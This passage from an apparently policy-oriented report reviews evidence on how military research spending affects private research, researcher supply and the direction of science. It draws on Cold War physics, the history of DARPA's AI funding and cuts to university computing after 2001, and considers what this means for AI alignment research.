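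The rise in US defense research spending after the attacks of September 2001, from 0.45 percent of GDP in 2001 to 0.60 percent in 2004, is a more direct illustration. The VoxEU summary compares aerospace and information technology, which depend heavily on defense, with other American industries. Trends in private research did not clearly differ between the two groups before the attacks, but afterwards private research grew rapidly in the defense-dependent industries relative to the rest.

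Moretti and colleagues found that other kinds of defense spending, such as ordinary weapons purchases and military pay, did not predict private research. They tested this because aircraft makers may have expected more orders for military planes and paid for research to win them, with or without public research money. Their result also held when they controlled for research tax credits, business taxes and the politics of the party in power. However, much of the variation in their prediction comes from country-wide changes in particular years, and the method lost its power when they tried to control for everything else that happened in a country that year.

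The study also covers jobs and pay, so it can be compared with Goolsbee. In industries that received more public money, the number of research workers rose by much more than their pay did, which suggests that supply was elastic. This evidence consists mostly of simple correlations, because the estimates based on defense budgets were too imprecise for firm conclusions, except at the level of French industries, where they showed a similar pattern. The two findings may also be compatible, since one industry can recruit engineers from other industries or from abroad. Supply to that industry is then elastic even if the country's total number of engineers barely changes. If an aerospace company hires a carmaker's engineers, for example, the data show growth in aerospace research and record the loss under the car industry.

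Public research money in one country also tended to raise private research in the same industry abroad, so an American build-up could speed up AI development elsewhere. The public money in the study went to companies. Public funding for universities and government laboratories had no significant effect on private research spending when it was added to the analysis.

The study did not compare defense research with other public research, and it cautioned that its results do not show defense research to be the best way to encourage innovation. It estimated that the increase in defense research after 2001 raised annual US productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points, about 1.5 percent of the growth rate at the time.

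### Productivity after defense and civilian research spending

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) directly compared defense and civilian research in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They studied the history of every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They kept the changes that did not seem to be reactions to the state of the economy, and traced what happened over the next 15 years. Their main measure was total factor productivity, the part of economic output that added labor and capital cannot explain.

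After an increase in nondefense research money, productivity did not change at first, then rose steadily. An increase that enlarged the stock of government-funded research by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. The estimated return on nondefense research was 140 to 210 percent a year. The number of researchers also grew by up to 0.5 percent within three to eight years, and after about ten years universities were awarding over 1 percent more doctorates in science and engineering.

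Defense research did not show the same pattern. In the main specification, productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in defense research funding, but the gain did not last, and estimates of the overall return varied too much to be useful. Doctorates, patents and other indicators did not rise consistently either.

The results on private research agree with those of Moretti and colleagues for the first several years, even though this finding seems to contradict theirs. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each extra dollar of defense research capital was followed by up to 85 cents of additional private research capital after about five years. Private research capital then fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Moretti and colleagues looked at private research one year after the public money, so they could not have seen such a reversal. They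 also compared industries, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at the whole economy, where losses in some industries can offset gains in others.

Secrecy is one likely reason defense research does less for productivity, since companies cannot build on results they never see. Another is the type of work funded. At the peak of a nondefense increase, 32 cents of each extra dollar went to basic research and 20 cents to applied research, while at the peak of a defense increase, up to 66 cents went to development. A better missile seeker has fewer uses elsewhere than a better theory of signal processing. The civilian benefits of defense research may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

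The return on nondefense research looks very high next to an often-cited estimate of 67 percent for research in general. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, points out that the lower figure is an average of all research, of which about 54 percent was private and 26 percent was for defense. The two estimates would be consistent if, for example, defense research returned nothing, nondefense research returned 175 percent and private research returned about 60 percent. This example shows only that a low return on defense research would fit the other figures, since Fieldhouse and Mertens could not estimate that return precisely.

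Past defense build-ups are an uncertain guide to the present one because defense and civilian research often grew together. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that a defense increase was followed by a rise in nondefense research capital of up to 93 cents per dollar, and they saw little sign that it took money from civilian agencies. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), they report that when Congress cut spending in recent decades, defense research bore most of the research cuts and civilian research was largely spared. The 2027 request would instead raise military research and cut civilian research. If civilian growth accounted for some of the benefits that followed earlier build-ups, the present one should not be expected to repeat them.

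### Wartime contracts, Air Force grants and US states

Fifteen years may be too short to see everything. Gross and Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the US government created in 1941 to pay outside laboratories for war research, including work on weapons, medicine and communications. They found effects that lasted long after the war. The contracts influenced which technologies Americans went on to patent and helped create regional clusters of high-technology industry, according to Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2020), in *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*

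The wartime office differed from an ordinary defense budget because it paid for a great deal of research in universities and company laboratories, on subjects such as antibiotics and electronic computing that had obvious peacetime uses. Its record shows that military money can benefit civilian science when it pays for broadly useful knowledge. The same money spent on production or narrow engineering would probably have contributed less.

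Who chooses the research topic may matter as much as the amount of funding. Howell and co-authors studied a reform of the Air Force's research grants for small companies. The Air Force had traditionally specified the technology it wanted, but the reform made some grants open, so companies could propose any idea that the Air Force might find useful. Winning an open grant helped companies raise venture capital and win later defense contracts, while specified grants had no comparable effect. Myers's results suggest one reason, which is that an open grant lets a company continue the kind of work it already knows, while a specified one may lead it to develop a product with a single customer.

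For AI safety, it is less clear whether an open or a specified call is better. An open call would let a small company propose a tool for detecting when a model behaves deceptively, which the Air Force might not have thought to request. But it would also let other companies propose whatever sells best, and the market for safety tools is small. A specified call for such tools could produce more safety research but attract fewer companies.

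Pallante and colleagues compared defense research spending across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1968 to 2017. When the national defense research budget rises, some states, such as California, regularly gain much more than others, such as Michigan. The researchers used these stable differences to separate the effect of the money from the reasons politicians may have had for sending it to a particular state.

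A 10 percent rise in defense research funding over four or five years increased private research in a state by 1.1 to 1.4 percent, or 57 to 72 cents for each public dollar. There was no significant effect over two or three years. Employment in research-intensive industries also rose, especially for engineers. The estimates are only moderately precise, and they share a limitation with the comparison of industries. The method measures how states that receive more money do relative to states that receive less. If a company moves its laboratory from Ohio to California to be near a new contract, the method counts a gain for California even though national research has not increased.

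The studies are easier to compare when their results are in the same units.

| Study | Where the effect is measured | Extra private research per public dollar or euro |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Industries in 26 countries, one year later | about 6 |
| Moretti and colleagues | US aerospace, 2002 | 0.64 |
| Moretti and colleagues | French firms, one year later | 0.85 |
| Pallante and colleagues | US states, over 4 to 5 years | 0.57 to 0.72 |
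| Fieldhouse and Mertens, defense | Whole US economy | up to 0.85 after 5 years, later down to −0.88 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens, nondefense | Whole US economy | up to 0.20 |

The estimate in the first row is unusually high because Moretti and colleagues measured a percentage response. In the average industry in their data, companies spent many times more on research than the government gave them, so a 5 percent rise in private spending is worth several times as much as a 10 percent rise in public funding. In American aerospace, where the government paid for much of the research, the same percentage response equals 64 cents per dollar. Most of the other estimates for defense fall between 50 and 90 cents, at least for the first five years.

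### A dispute about the years since 1985

Most of these studies report a single average over a long period. That average could hide a change in the effect, since the Pentagon dominated advanced technology in 1960 and does not today. Boysen-Hogrefe (2025) re-examined earlier work by Deleidi and Mazzucato on American data since 1947 and argued that the effect did change. The study found that the evidence for crowding in was strongest between 1966 and 1985. From 1985 onwards, military research seemed to displace private research.

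Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026), in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, replied with new estimates for 1947 to 2018. They again found that public research money leads to more private research, and that military and civilian research have statistically similar effects on the economy. They objected that Boysen-Hogrefe reported only how private research moved from quarter to quarter, because the total effect can still be positive if large early gains outweigh losses several years later. They also defended an assumption Boysen-Hogrefe had questioned, that military research budgets do not react to the economy within the same quarter. That assumption seems reasonable, since budgets take many months to pass.

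Their answer on timing is less convincing. They checked the stability of the results by re-estimating the model with one decade left out each time. Every run still contains most of the older data, so a relationship that held until 1985 and then disappeared could pass the test. It is therefore unsettled whether military research still increases private research in the period most relevant to AI. The finding that military and civilian research have similar effects also needs care, because two imprecise estimates can be statistically similar even when the true effects differ.

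### Applying the results to AI

The percentage estimates cannot simply be applied to AI. Suppose companies spend $50 on AI research for every dollar the military spends. A 10 percent increase in military spending would add 10 cents. If companies responded by spending 5 percent more, they would add $2.50, or $25 for each extra public dollar. No one has proposed a reason companies would respond so strongly to a customer that pays for so little of their work. The dollar estimates are more plausible, but they come from industries such as aerospace, where the government was the leading customer.

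Moretti and colleagues give three reasons why public money might draw in private research: it can cover fixed costs, such as a laboratory that a company later uses for civilian projects; it can help firms that cannot borrow; and it can produce knowledge that other firms use. The largest AI developers and their cloud partners hardly need military money to cover fixed costs or make up for a lack of credit. Classified data centers would be of little use for civilian projects, and classified results would not spread. Military money is more likely to draw in private research at small companies. For example, a start-up that makes navigation software for drones may well be short of money, and a contract could help it attract investors.

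Much of the autonomous warfare request would buy drones, which would not count as research in these studies. Moretti and colleagues found no link between ordinary weapons purchases and private research, so drone purchases, even those labeled as research in the budget, should not be expected to have the effects they found for research money.

The labor-market model carries over better, because it requires only that researchers be scarce. In AI as a whole, the military is a small employer compared with technology companies. If it hired 100 of the 10,000 researchers in the example, pay would rise by about 1 percent and 67 people would leave civilian work. Competition among companies probably affects AI salaries much more than the Pentagon does. But if the same 100 people had to come from a narrow specialty, such as a group of 500 specialists in controlling groups of drones, pay would rise by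 22 percent, and the 67 people leaving civilian work would make up more than an eighth of the specialty. The effect should be greatest where the military's needs are concentrated and where the work requires a clearance.

When pay rises, universities and nonprofits are likely to lose a larger share of their researchers than companies do. A university group or a nonprofit usually has a fixed grant, so when salaries rise by 10 percent it can afford about 10 percent fewer people. A company that expects large profits from AI will pay more to keep its staff. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 researchers in the first example work for companies with a demand elasticity of 0.5, and 2,000 work for universities and nonprofits with an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity is still 0.6, and pay still rises by 10 percent when the military hires 900 people. Companies lose 400 researchers, or 5 percent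 of their staff, while universities and nonprofits lose 200, or 10 percent.

The second group does much of the open research on AI alignment, so a build-up could hurt that research more than would be expected from the overall figures, even if no alignment researcher took a military job. For example, an AI company that lost an engineer to a drone maker could hire a replacement who would otherwise have joined an alignment group. But people who chose alignment because they think it important may be less willing to leave than the average researcher, and Myers's finding that scientists stay close to their topics supports this. Neither effect has been measured for AI.

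Romer considered the argument that research subsidies could at least buy more equipment, and replied that equipment made up only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending. In advanced AI, by contrast, computing is a major cost, so more of each military dollar would go to chips and data centers and less to salaries. Goolsbee's estimates therefore probably overstate the effect on pay and leave out the effect on the price of computing.

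The same model gives a rough estimate of that second effect. Spread over four years, the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request equals about 3 percent of the four largest technology companies' yearly spending. Even if chip makers could not increase production at all, other buyers would give up roughly that 3 percent, and prices would rise by about 5 percent, assuming a demand elasticity of 0.6. As with salaries, buyers on fixed budgets would lose the most. However, chip makers can add capacity faster than universities can expand a field of research.

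In the long run, the supply of researchers depends on civilian research funding, which the 2027 request would cut. In the data Fieldhouse and Mertens examined, civilian research funding increased the number of new doctorates after seven or eight years, but defense funding did not do so consistently. A build-up that came with more fellowships and university grants, as in the Cold War, would raise the supply elasticity over time. In the model, raising it from 0.3 to 2 reduces the civilian loss from 600 researchers to 208. If Congress increased military demand while cutting civilian science, more of that loss could become permanent.

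## Histories of Cold War physics, computing and AI

The statistical studies estimate how much research follows military money but reveal little about its content. Histories of the Cold War add some detail. Physics is the best-documented case, since defense agencies paid for so much of it and historians have had decades to study the budgets, letters and exam papers. AI's own military history began in the early 1960s, when the field was only a few years old.

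### Did military money change physics?

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physicists away from fundamental questions and toward techniques and devices. The argument has five steps:

1. Funding for physics grew enormously during and after the Second World War.
2. Almost all of the new money came from defense agencies.
3. Those agencies paid for physics because they wanted useful techniques and people who had mastered them.
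4. Physicists adapted by choosing problems that suited their funders.
5. Physicists went on describing this work as fundamental, and many believed it.

Forman supported the first two steps with figures that the physicist and historian David Kaiser (2020) went through in a lecture at MIT. US funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. Defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. These percentages include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a formally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program.

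Forman based the later steps mostly on the history of one field, quantum electronics, which produced the laser. Forman concluded that physicists had "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had" (quoted in Kaiser, 2020, *Cold War Classroom*).

In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles replied that military money had not diverted physics from some truer course, because no such course existed. He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957. He drew on the history of government policy, including the Korean War's permanent effect on research budgets and the advisory committee that gave scientists access to the White House from 1951. In his account, physics flourished and became more varied, with growth in both electronics and high-energy particle physics, which had much less to do with weapons.

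The two historians agree about who funded the physicists but disagree about what physicists would have done without military money. This disagreement is very hard to resolve with evidence from the United States alone. The obvious test would compare physicists who had military money with similar physicists who had civilian money, but if defense agencies supplied 96 to 98 percent of the funding, as Forman's figures indicate, hardly any American physicists were in the second group.

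Some physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics built military devices and also published on fundamental questions. Marlan Scully, for example, worked on military devices and on the foundations of quantum theory, and each line of work helped the other. If device work had displaced fundamental work, these physicists should have published little on fundamental questions, so their publications are evidence against the strongest form of Forman's claim. However, a few productive individuals cannot show how the whole field divided its time.

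Some of the disagreement is about values. Whether a better atomic clock is less fundamental than a new particle depends on what one thinks physics is for, which historians cannot settle from archives. They can check the narrower question of whether particular kinds of work shrank when military funding rose sharply and recovered when it fell.

Kaiser criticized Forman's explanation as "dollar determinism" because Forman did not explain how a budget changes what scientists think about. Kaiser argued that the money filled classrooms, and that full classrooms changed what professors taught.

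### The boom and bust in physicists

Before World War II, the number of physics doctorates that US universities awarded each year doubled about every 13 years. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years, according to *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012). No other field grew as fast. By the mid-1950s, universities were producing as many physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

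Growth then slowed until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Annual doctorates rose from about 500 in 1960 to about 1,600 in 1970, according to the optics society Optica. The number of universities awarding them grew from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

Much of the second surge followed from the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which provided about $1 billion for education in subjects that Congress considered important for defense. In its first four years, the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or about 1,750 a year. American universities were then awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser estimates that the act almost immediately raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in these fields by 70 percent.

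Supporters of the law repeated a claim that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The ratio came from studies by Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, who had warned at length against reading too much into it. It covered engineering, agriculture and health, but not science or mathematics. DeWitt's own tables showed the United States leading two to one in physics. Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble, in which exaggerated claims attract money, which then seems to confirm them.

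Comparing countries helps to separate the effects of Cold War policy from the general growth of universities. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest military programs and also the largest booms in physics. The Soviet Union matched the American pattern most closely, and its number of working physicists rose by 10.7 percent a year from 1951 to 1974. In Britain, physics doctorates grew at the same rate as doctorates in all fields during the decade after Sputnik, and in Canada they grew more slowly.

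The growth ended abruptly. Kaiser gives several years of records from an American Institute of Physics service that matched new physicists with employers.

| Year | Job seekers registered | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 percent by 1980, compared with 8 percent across all fields. Kaiser attributes the fall to several simultaneous causes. Pentagon auditors questioned whether basic research at universities had been a good investment, and students protested against the Pentagon's presence on campus. The government ended draft deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in defense and education spending.

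The supply of physicists responded strongly to the money because the government paid for their training. But a student who started a doctorate in the mid-1960s, when jobs still outnumbered applicants, could finish it in 1971, when there were 20 applicants for each job. Economists have not been able to warn students of such reversals. Kaiser cites a National Research Council panel that reviewed forecasts of supply and demand for scientists since the 1950s and concluded that none had been accurate.

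Funders that paid for training often hired the graduates. In 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who completed doctorates with support from the Atomic Energy Commission went to work for it. Some may have wanted such a job from the start, so the figure does not show how many careers the money changed.

The boom in physics did not bring in a wider range of people either. Women earned about 16 percent of American bachelor's degrees in physics in the 1930s but only 4 percent in the 1950s.

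### What larger classes did to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics predicts the behavior of atoms and smaller particles very accurately, but physicists have argued since the 1920s about what its equations mean. Robert Oppenheimer's course at Berkeley in the 1930s had about 25 students, and nearly a fifth of the lecture notes dealt with such questions. In the 1950s most American courses moved quickly past them to calculations, as Kaiser (2020) recounts in *Quantum Legacies*.

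Kaiser collected notes from first-year graduate courses of the 1950s and compared them with enrollment records. The courses fell into two groups.

| | Courses that dwelt on interpretation | Courses that focused on calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of students | 12.7 | 39.3 |
| Share of notes on interpretation | 12.8% | 2.6% |

Classes that were three times as large spent about a fifth as much of their time on what the theory means. A professor can discuss a paradox with a dozen students but has trouble grading a hundred essays about it.

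Kaiser considered other explanations. Physicists had not solved the puzzles, which researchers in other countries were still studying. Wartime work on radar and the atomic bomb might have made professors more practical, but some veterans of those projects kept teaching the old way. Lothar Nordheim, for instance, who had directed the physics division at Oak Ridge, one of the main bomb laboratories, raised the problem of causality in the first lecture of a course he taught to a dozen students at Duke University in 1950. Industry was also hiring more physicists, but a department's teaching style did not correlate with where its students found jobs.

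The change also reversed when enrollments fell. American physicists published 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics between 1949 and 1979, with 6,261 homework problems, of which only about 10 percent asked for an answer in words. In one textbook from 1976, after enrollments had fallen, more than half did. Stanford admitted 37 new graduate students in physics in 1969 and 16 in 1972. In 1972, short-answer or essay questions made up 40 percent of the department's general exam, nearly double their share in the previous decade.

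In Western Europe, where enrollments put little pressure on teaching after the war, textbooks kept their long sections on philosophy. In Britain and Canada, enrollments grew as they did in the United States, and the textbooks were similar to American ones.

This is stronger evidence than most histories can offer because it compares departments, countries and periods, but it is still correlational. Universities changed in many ways around 1970, and students who had marched against the Vietnam War may have wanted a different kind of physics course regardless of class size. Kaiser also doesn't regard the calculating style as a decline. The later textbooks contained problems that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier.

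Class size could also affect research. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist whose research and teaching the department chair considered more than adequate. The department had over 200 graduate students to supervise, and the theorist worked on difficult questions in quantum field theory that did not divide easily into thesis topics.

Some questions in alignment research, such as what it would mean for a model to have a goal, are similarly hard to turn into a dozen theses that students can finish on time. If a defense build-up paid for many more AI students, their supervisors might prefer problems with clear methods and scores, even if the military funder had no preference.

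### From open-ended grants to military relevance

The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958 in response to Sputnik. In 1962 it opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist interested in how people and computers could work together. Licklider gave large grants to a few universities and mostly let the researchers choose which problems to work on. In 1963 MIT received about $2 million to start Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer and supported the university's AI group. Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University became the other main centers.

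The military spent this money to improve command and control, a goal broad enough to cover almost anything done with a computer. Researchers used it to study chess, mathematical proof, vision and language. They could also buy computers that few universities could otherwise afford, and keep a group together for years without proving that each project would work. But the funding was concentrated at a few favored universities, so a good idea elsewhere had far less chance of support.

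In 1969 Congress made it harder for the Pentagon to justify research grants. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, thought civilian agencies should fund most academic science. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1970, barred the Pentagon from funding research without a clear relationship to a specific military function or operation. A year later Congress softened the rule, requiring only that the secretary of defense see a potential relationship.

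The legal change was brief, but program managers became more cautious. They asked researchers to explain what the military would gain, and in the mid-1970s the agency's director, George Heilmeier, pressed AI laboratories for practical results. Histories of AI often attribute the field's years of scarce funding to the amendment. Its effect is hard to isolate, because the Vietnam War was also straining the budget and AI researchers had not delivered some of what they promised.

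A speech recognition program illustrates the new approach. In 1971 the agency set a five-year target for systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target in 1976, but only with a very restricted grammar and far too slowly for practical use. The agency did not fund a follow-on program, because the target had left out much of what the agency needed.

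Over the following decades, computer science as a whole continued to depend on public money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the federal government had supplied roughly 70 percent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering since 1976. That share includes money from civilian agencies, so it overstates the military's role.

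### Strategic Computing and the turn to benchmarks

The Reagan build-up brought a much larger AI program. DARPA announced Strategic Computing in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese plan for a new generation of intelligent computers. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA spent about $1 billion on the program over ten years. It planned to combine advances in chips, computer design and AI software in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

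The plan depended on progress at every level at once. The vehicle project needed better vision software, and that software needed faster computers that other contractors were still designing. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a few kilometers of road at up to about 20 kilometers an hour, although changes in light and shadow confused it. DARPA ended the project soon afterwards. Jacob Schwartz, a new head of the agency's computing office, was skeptical of AI and cut funding for it. By 1993 the agency had shifted to high-performance computing.

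Roland and Shiman judged that the program failed to achieve its main aim, machine intelligence, but advanced several of the component technologies. The program also trained people, and Carnegie Mellon continued to work on self-driving vehicles after the Army's demonstrations ended. For researchers, the build-up meant about five years of rapid growth followed by cuts, as had happened on a larger scale in physics.

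DARPA's other change in the 1980s, scoring competing research groups on a shared test, had a more lasting effect. The agency had largely withdrawn from speech recognition after 1976. When it returned in the mid-1980s, it gave all the funded groups the same task and data. The government's standards laboratory then scored their systems on recordings the developers had not seen. Program managers could now show their superiors a falling error rate, and researchers could tell whether a rival's method was better than their own.

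The same approach spread to information retrieval and to extracting facts from text. It favored statistical methods, which developers could tune to a score, over attempts to build in a theory of grammar or meaning. According to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a 2023 interview study by Sireesh Gururaja and others concluded that the move from "patient" funding to benchmarks had changed both the direction and the culture of language research.

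Benchmarks both help and hinder safety research. They make claims about AI systems checkable, and tests for dangerous abilities use the same basic method. But a benchmark rewards whatever its designers thought to measure, so a group that wants to know why a model works, and not only how often, may have nothing to enter in the competition. No one can say how much of the field's reliance on benchmarks DARPA caused. IBM was developing statistical speech recognition in the 1970s, and cheaper computing would have favored that approach even without DARPA.

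### How grant calls steer academic AI

Widder and colleagues studied the Pentagon's influence on more recent academic AI through its grant solicitations, which invite researchers to apply for money. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the government's public database, kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon, and used the 7,187 of those that were PDF files, dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

They built a search engine for these documents, grouped solicitations with nearly identical titles to find recurring programs, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose what to read. They based their conclusions on their own close reading, mainly of three recurring programs that the Pentagon classes as basic research and of DARPA calls that mention AI. They describe the results as indicative and did not try to measure how common each pattern is.

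Calls for basic research often mentioned military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" proposals but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for historically Black colleges asked for work on laser sensing and suggested it could help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about such uses, while the selection criteria encourage them to write proposals with the military in mind.

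The calls also shared a way of presenting problems, which the study names "one small problem". The writer praises a method's success, points out that it fails under realistic conditions, and asks for research to close the gap. In a 2021 call on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the writer praised the method's success at chess and Go but doubted its usefulness for practical problems.

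Research topics that once had other purposes gradually shifted toward AI. In 2016, the neuroscience section of the Vannevar Bush call covered recovery from brain injuries and ways to help soldiers cope with sleep loss and too much information. Later versions focused mostly on using the brain as a source of ideas for AI and on using brain-machine connections to link soldiers with AI systems. Neuroscientists who studied recovery from injury would have found less to apply for in the later calls.

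New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became popular in academic research, which suggests that Pentagon officials were following the field as well as leading it. Widder and colleagues therefore describe a "mutual enlistment", in which the Pentagon and researchers each adopt some of the other's aims.

Several of the calls were for work that overlaps with AI safety. One from 2018 cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Others noted that tiny changes in the input can make a system fail and that deep learning offers few guarantees about behavior. Some ruled out deep learning. By about 2020, the calls presented the spread of AI as inevitable but still listed many of the same faults. A military funder may thus pay for research on reliability and still be determined to deploy the technology before that research succeeds.

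The study has an important gap because it relies on solicitations, which show what an agency hoped to fund but not which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. Researchers may add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal without changing their work. The study also did not compare the Pentagon's calls with those of civilian agencies, which have their own missions and follow research trends too. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the awarded contracts would deepen their analysis.

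*The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (Cook, 2021) looked at five years of papers from two conferences on AI in games and found 28 with military funding or an author at a military organization, 15 of them in the latest year. The true number is probably higher, because most papers did not name their funders. The count shows that military money reached even research on AI in games, but not whether it changed what anyone studied.

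### How free were the researchers?

There is a good case that military patrons often gave scientists what they asked for. Licklider's grants are one example, and the Atomic Energy Commission's accelerators are another. In 1948 the commission's scientific advisers said that physics needed only one new particle accelerator of the largest type, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale. A 1951 commission memo proposed setting the number of accelerators by dividing the number of willing nuclear physicists by five, the size of an effective team. Kaiser recounts both episodes. The commission was paying for a reserve of experts it could call on in a crisis, and it cared less about what they studied in the meantime.

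This kind of freedom depends on why the patron is paying. It lasted while officials believed that having good physicists or computer scientists available was worth the money, and it shrank once auditors and Congress asked for specific results. Many grants had conditions from the start, and an essay in Berfrois argues that most Cold War research money did, even when it came from patrons who interfered little. Forman would add that scientists can feel free while the available equipment, colleagues and jobs narrow what they consider worth doing.

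The 1960s model of long grants, few conditions and open publication would be attractive for alignment research if it returned. The 2027 budget request, which cuts basic research, resembles Strategic Computing more than Project MAC.

Histories also make military funding look more productive than it was, because successes are better documented than failures. Participants write memoirs about the internet and the laser, and agencies publicize these inventions. Few people write about grants that produced nothing, and some failures are still classified. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military planned its transport with DART, an AI-based scheduling program. DARPA officials later said that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI. Even if they were right about the savings, they did not consider what the same researchers would have produced with civilian money.

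That comparison is missing from nearly every case, and the laboratories in the best-known histories, such as those at MIT and Stanford, were already unusual before the military money arrived. Kaiser observes that historians have not built a general account by accumulating studies of single laboratories, and recommends counting across many institutions to find patterns worth a closer look. For AI, that would mean linking grant calls to the awards that followed and comparing what the winners and the unsuccessful applicants published before and after the decisions.

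## Research before and after September 2001

Almost all Cold War physicists worked with military money, so historians have no comparison group. The years after September 11, 2001 are somewhat more informative, because funding and rules both changed within about two years and the agencies had counts from before and after those changes. In computing, DARPA kept up its spending but gave universities much less of it. In biology, a civilian agency received a very large sum for work on germs that terrorists might use, while Congress restricted who could handle them.

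### DARPA's money for university computing

In 2005, staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked DARPA how much it spent on computer science and how much of that went to universities. DARPA does not budget by field, so its officials went through more than 400 projects and picked out those with a significant computer science component. The House Committee on Science's hearing record, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S* (2005), reports that total spending rose from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the universities' share fell from $214 million (39 percent) to $123 million (21 percent). The universities still had $207 million in 2002, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*, so nearly all of the fall came in the following two years.

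The count covers only contracts on which a university was the main contractor. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, told the committee that universities received another $75 million as subcontractors in 2003, across all fields. Even if computer scientists alone had received a similar sum in subcontracts in 2004 and nothing in 2001, their total from contracts and subcontracts would still have fallen between those years.

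DARPA gave figures for four of its reasons for the decline. The table's row for other work is the total minus those four programs.

| Program | To universities, 2001, $ millions | 2004, $ millions | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 67 | 14 | The work moved from research to building supercomputers |
| Intelligent software | 28 | 8 | The research matured into applications |
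| Computer security | 20 | 4 | More of the program became classified |
| Predicting terrorist threats | 11 to 12 | 0 | Congress ended the program |
| Other computer science | about 88 | about 97 | |

The four programs account for about $100 million in losses, including $73 million from the two that had moved closer to finished products and only $16 million from the one that became more secret. DARPA's fifth reason was that classified computing programs, which gave universities no money, had grown markedly. DARPA did not state an amount, so secrecy could account for well over $16 million in losses.

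It is also unclear how much of the change the attacks caused. The supercomputer program might have reached its construction phase anyway, and Tether had only become director in 2001. Computing Research Association data that the committee cited show that DARPA's share of funding at leading computer science departments fell by about half between 1999 and 2004, a period that starts two years before the attacks.

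### The dispute in Congress

Computer scientists objected to the conditions of DARPA funding as well as the amounts. DARPA had begun deciding every 12 to 18 months whether to continue each project, a short time for basic research. Many grants allowed only American citizens to work as graduate assistants. Leonard Kleinrock, one of the developers of the internet's predecessor, turned down a DARPA project for that reason, according to a New York Times article that the House Committee on Science reprinted.

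The sharpest disagreement was over a program on networks of small sensors. Deborah Estrin of UCLA said DARPA had asked her group to remove public links to software from the program. Scientists at Berkeley had a similar dispute, although a contract had promised open-source release. Tether replied that the university research was unclassified and scientists could publish their concepts and algorithms, but the Pentagon would protect the source code and military applications. He added that the program had given universities $26.1 million, up from the planned $18.8 million.

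William Wulf, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the committee that ideas typically take about 15 years to get from laboratory to product. If funding stopped, companies would not notice for years, and nobody could know which inventions had been lost. Wulf also thought, based on experience and examples rather than measurements, that researchers short of money propose projects less likely to fail and teach their students to do the same.

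Tether noted that the critics never named the research that was not being done. It was fair to ask for this evidence, but Wulf's argument implies that nobody could have provided it in 2005.

Tether also said that DARPA still gave universities about $450 million a year across all fields, and that its basic research budget had tripled, from $54.9 million in 1999 to $169.9 million in 2005. These figures are evidence against the charge that DARPA had turned against universities, but they do not address the complaint about computer science. Tether suggested that computer science had lost ground because universities now favored projects that combine several disciplines, but DARPA's own list of reasons does not include this explanation. The Computing Research Association (CRA) treated that list as a concession.

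Many of the affected researchers turned to the National Science Foundation. Its computing directorate received 2,000 proposals in 1999 and 6,500 in 2004. In 2004 it funded only 16 percent of them, the lowest rate of any directorate. Peter Freeman, who ran it, attributed the rise in proposals partly to the Pentagon's withdrawal. But the 24 leading computer science departments had also added nearly 300 professors in four years, an increase of 27 percent, and physicists and biologists had started applying for computing grants. The foundation had also chosen to make larger grants, so it could fund fewer. The committee's staff could not tell how much of the pressure on the foundation came from DARPA.

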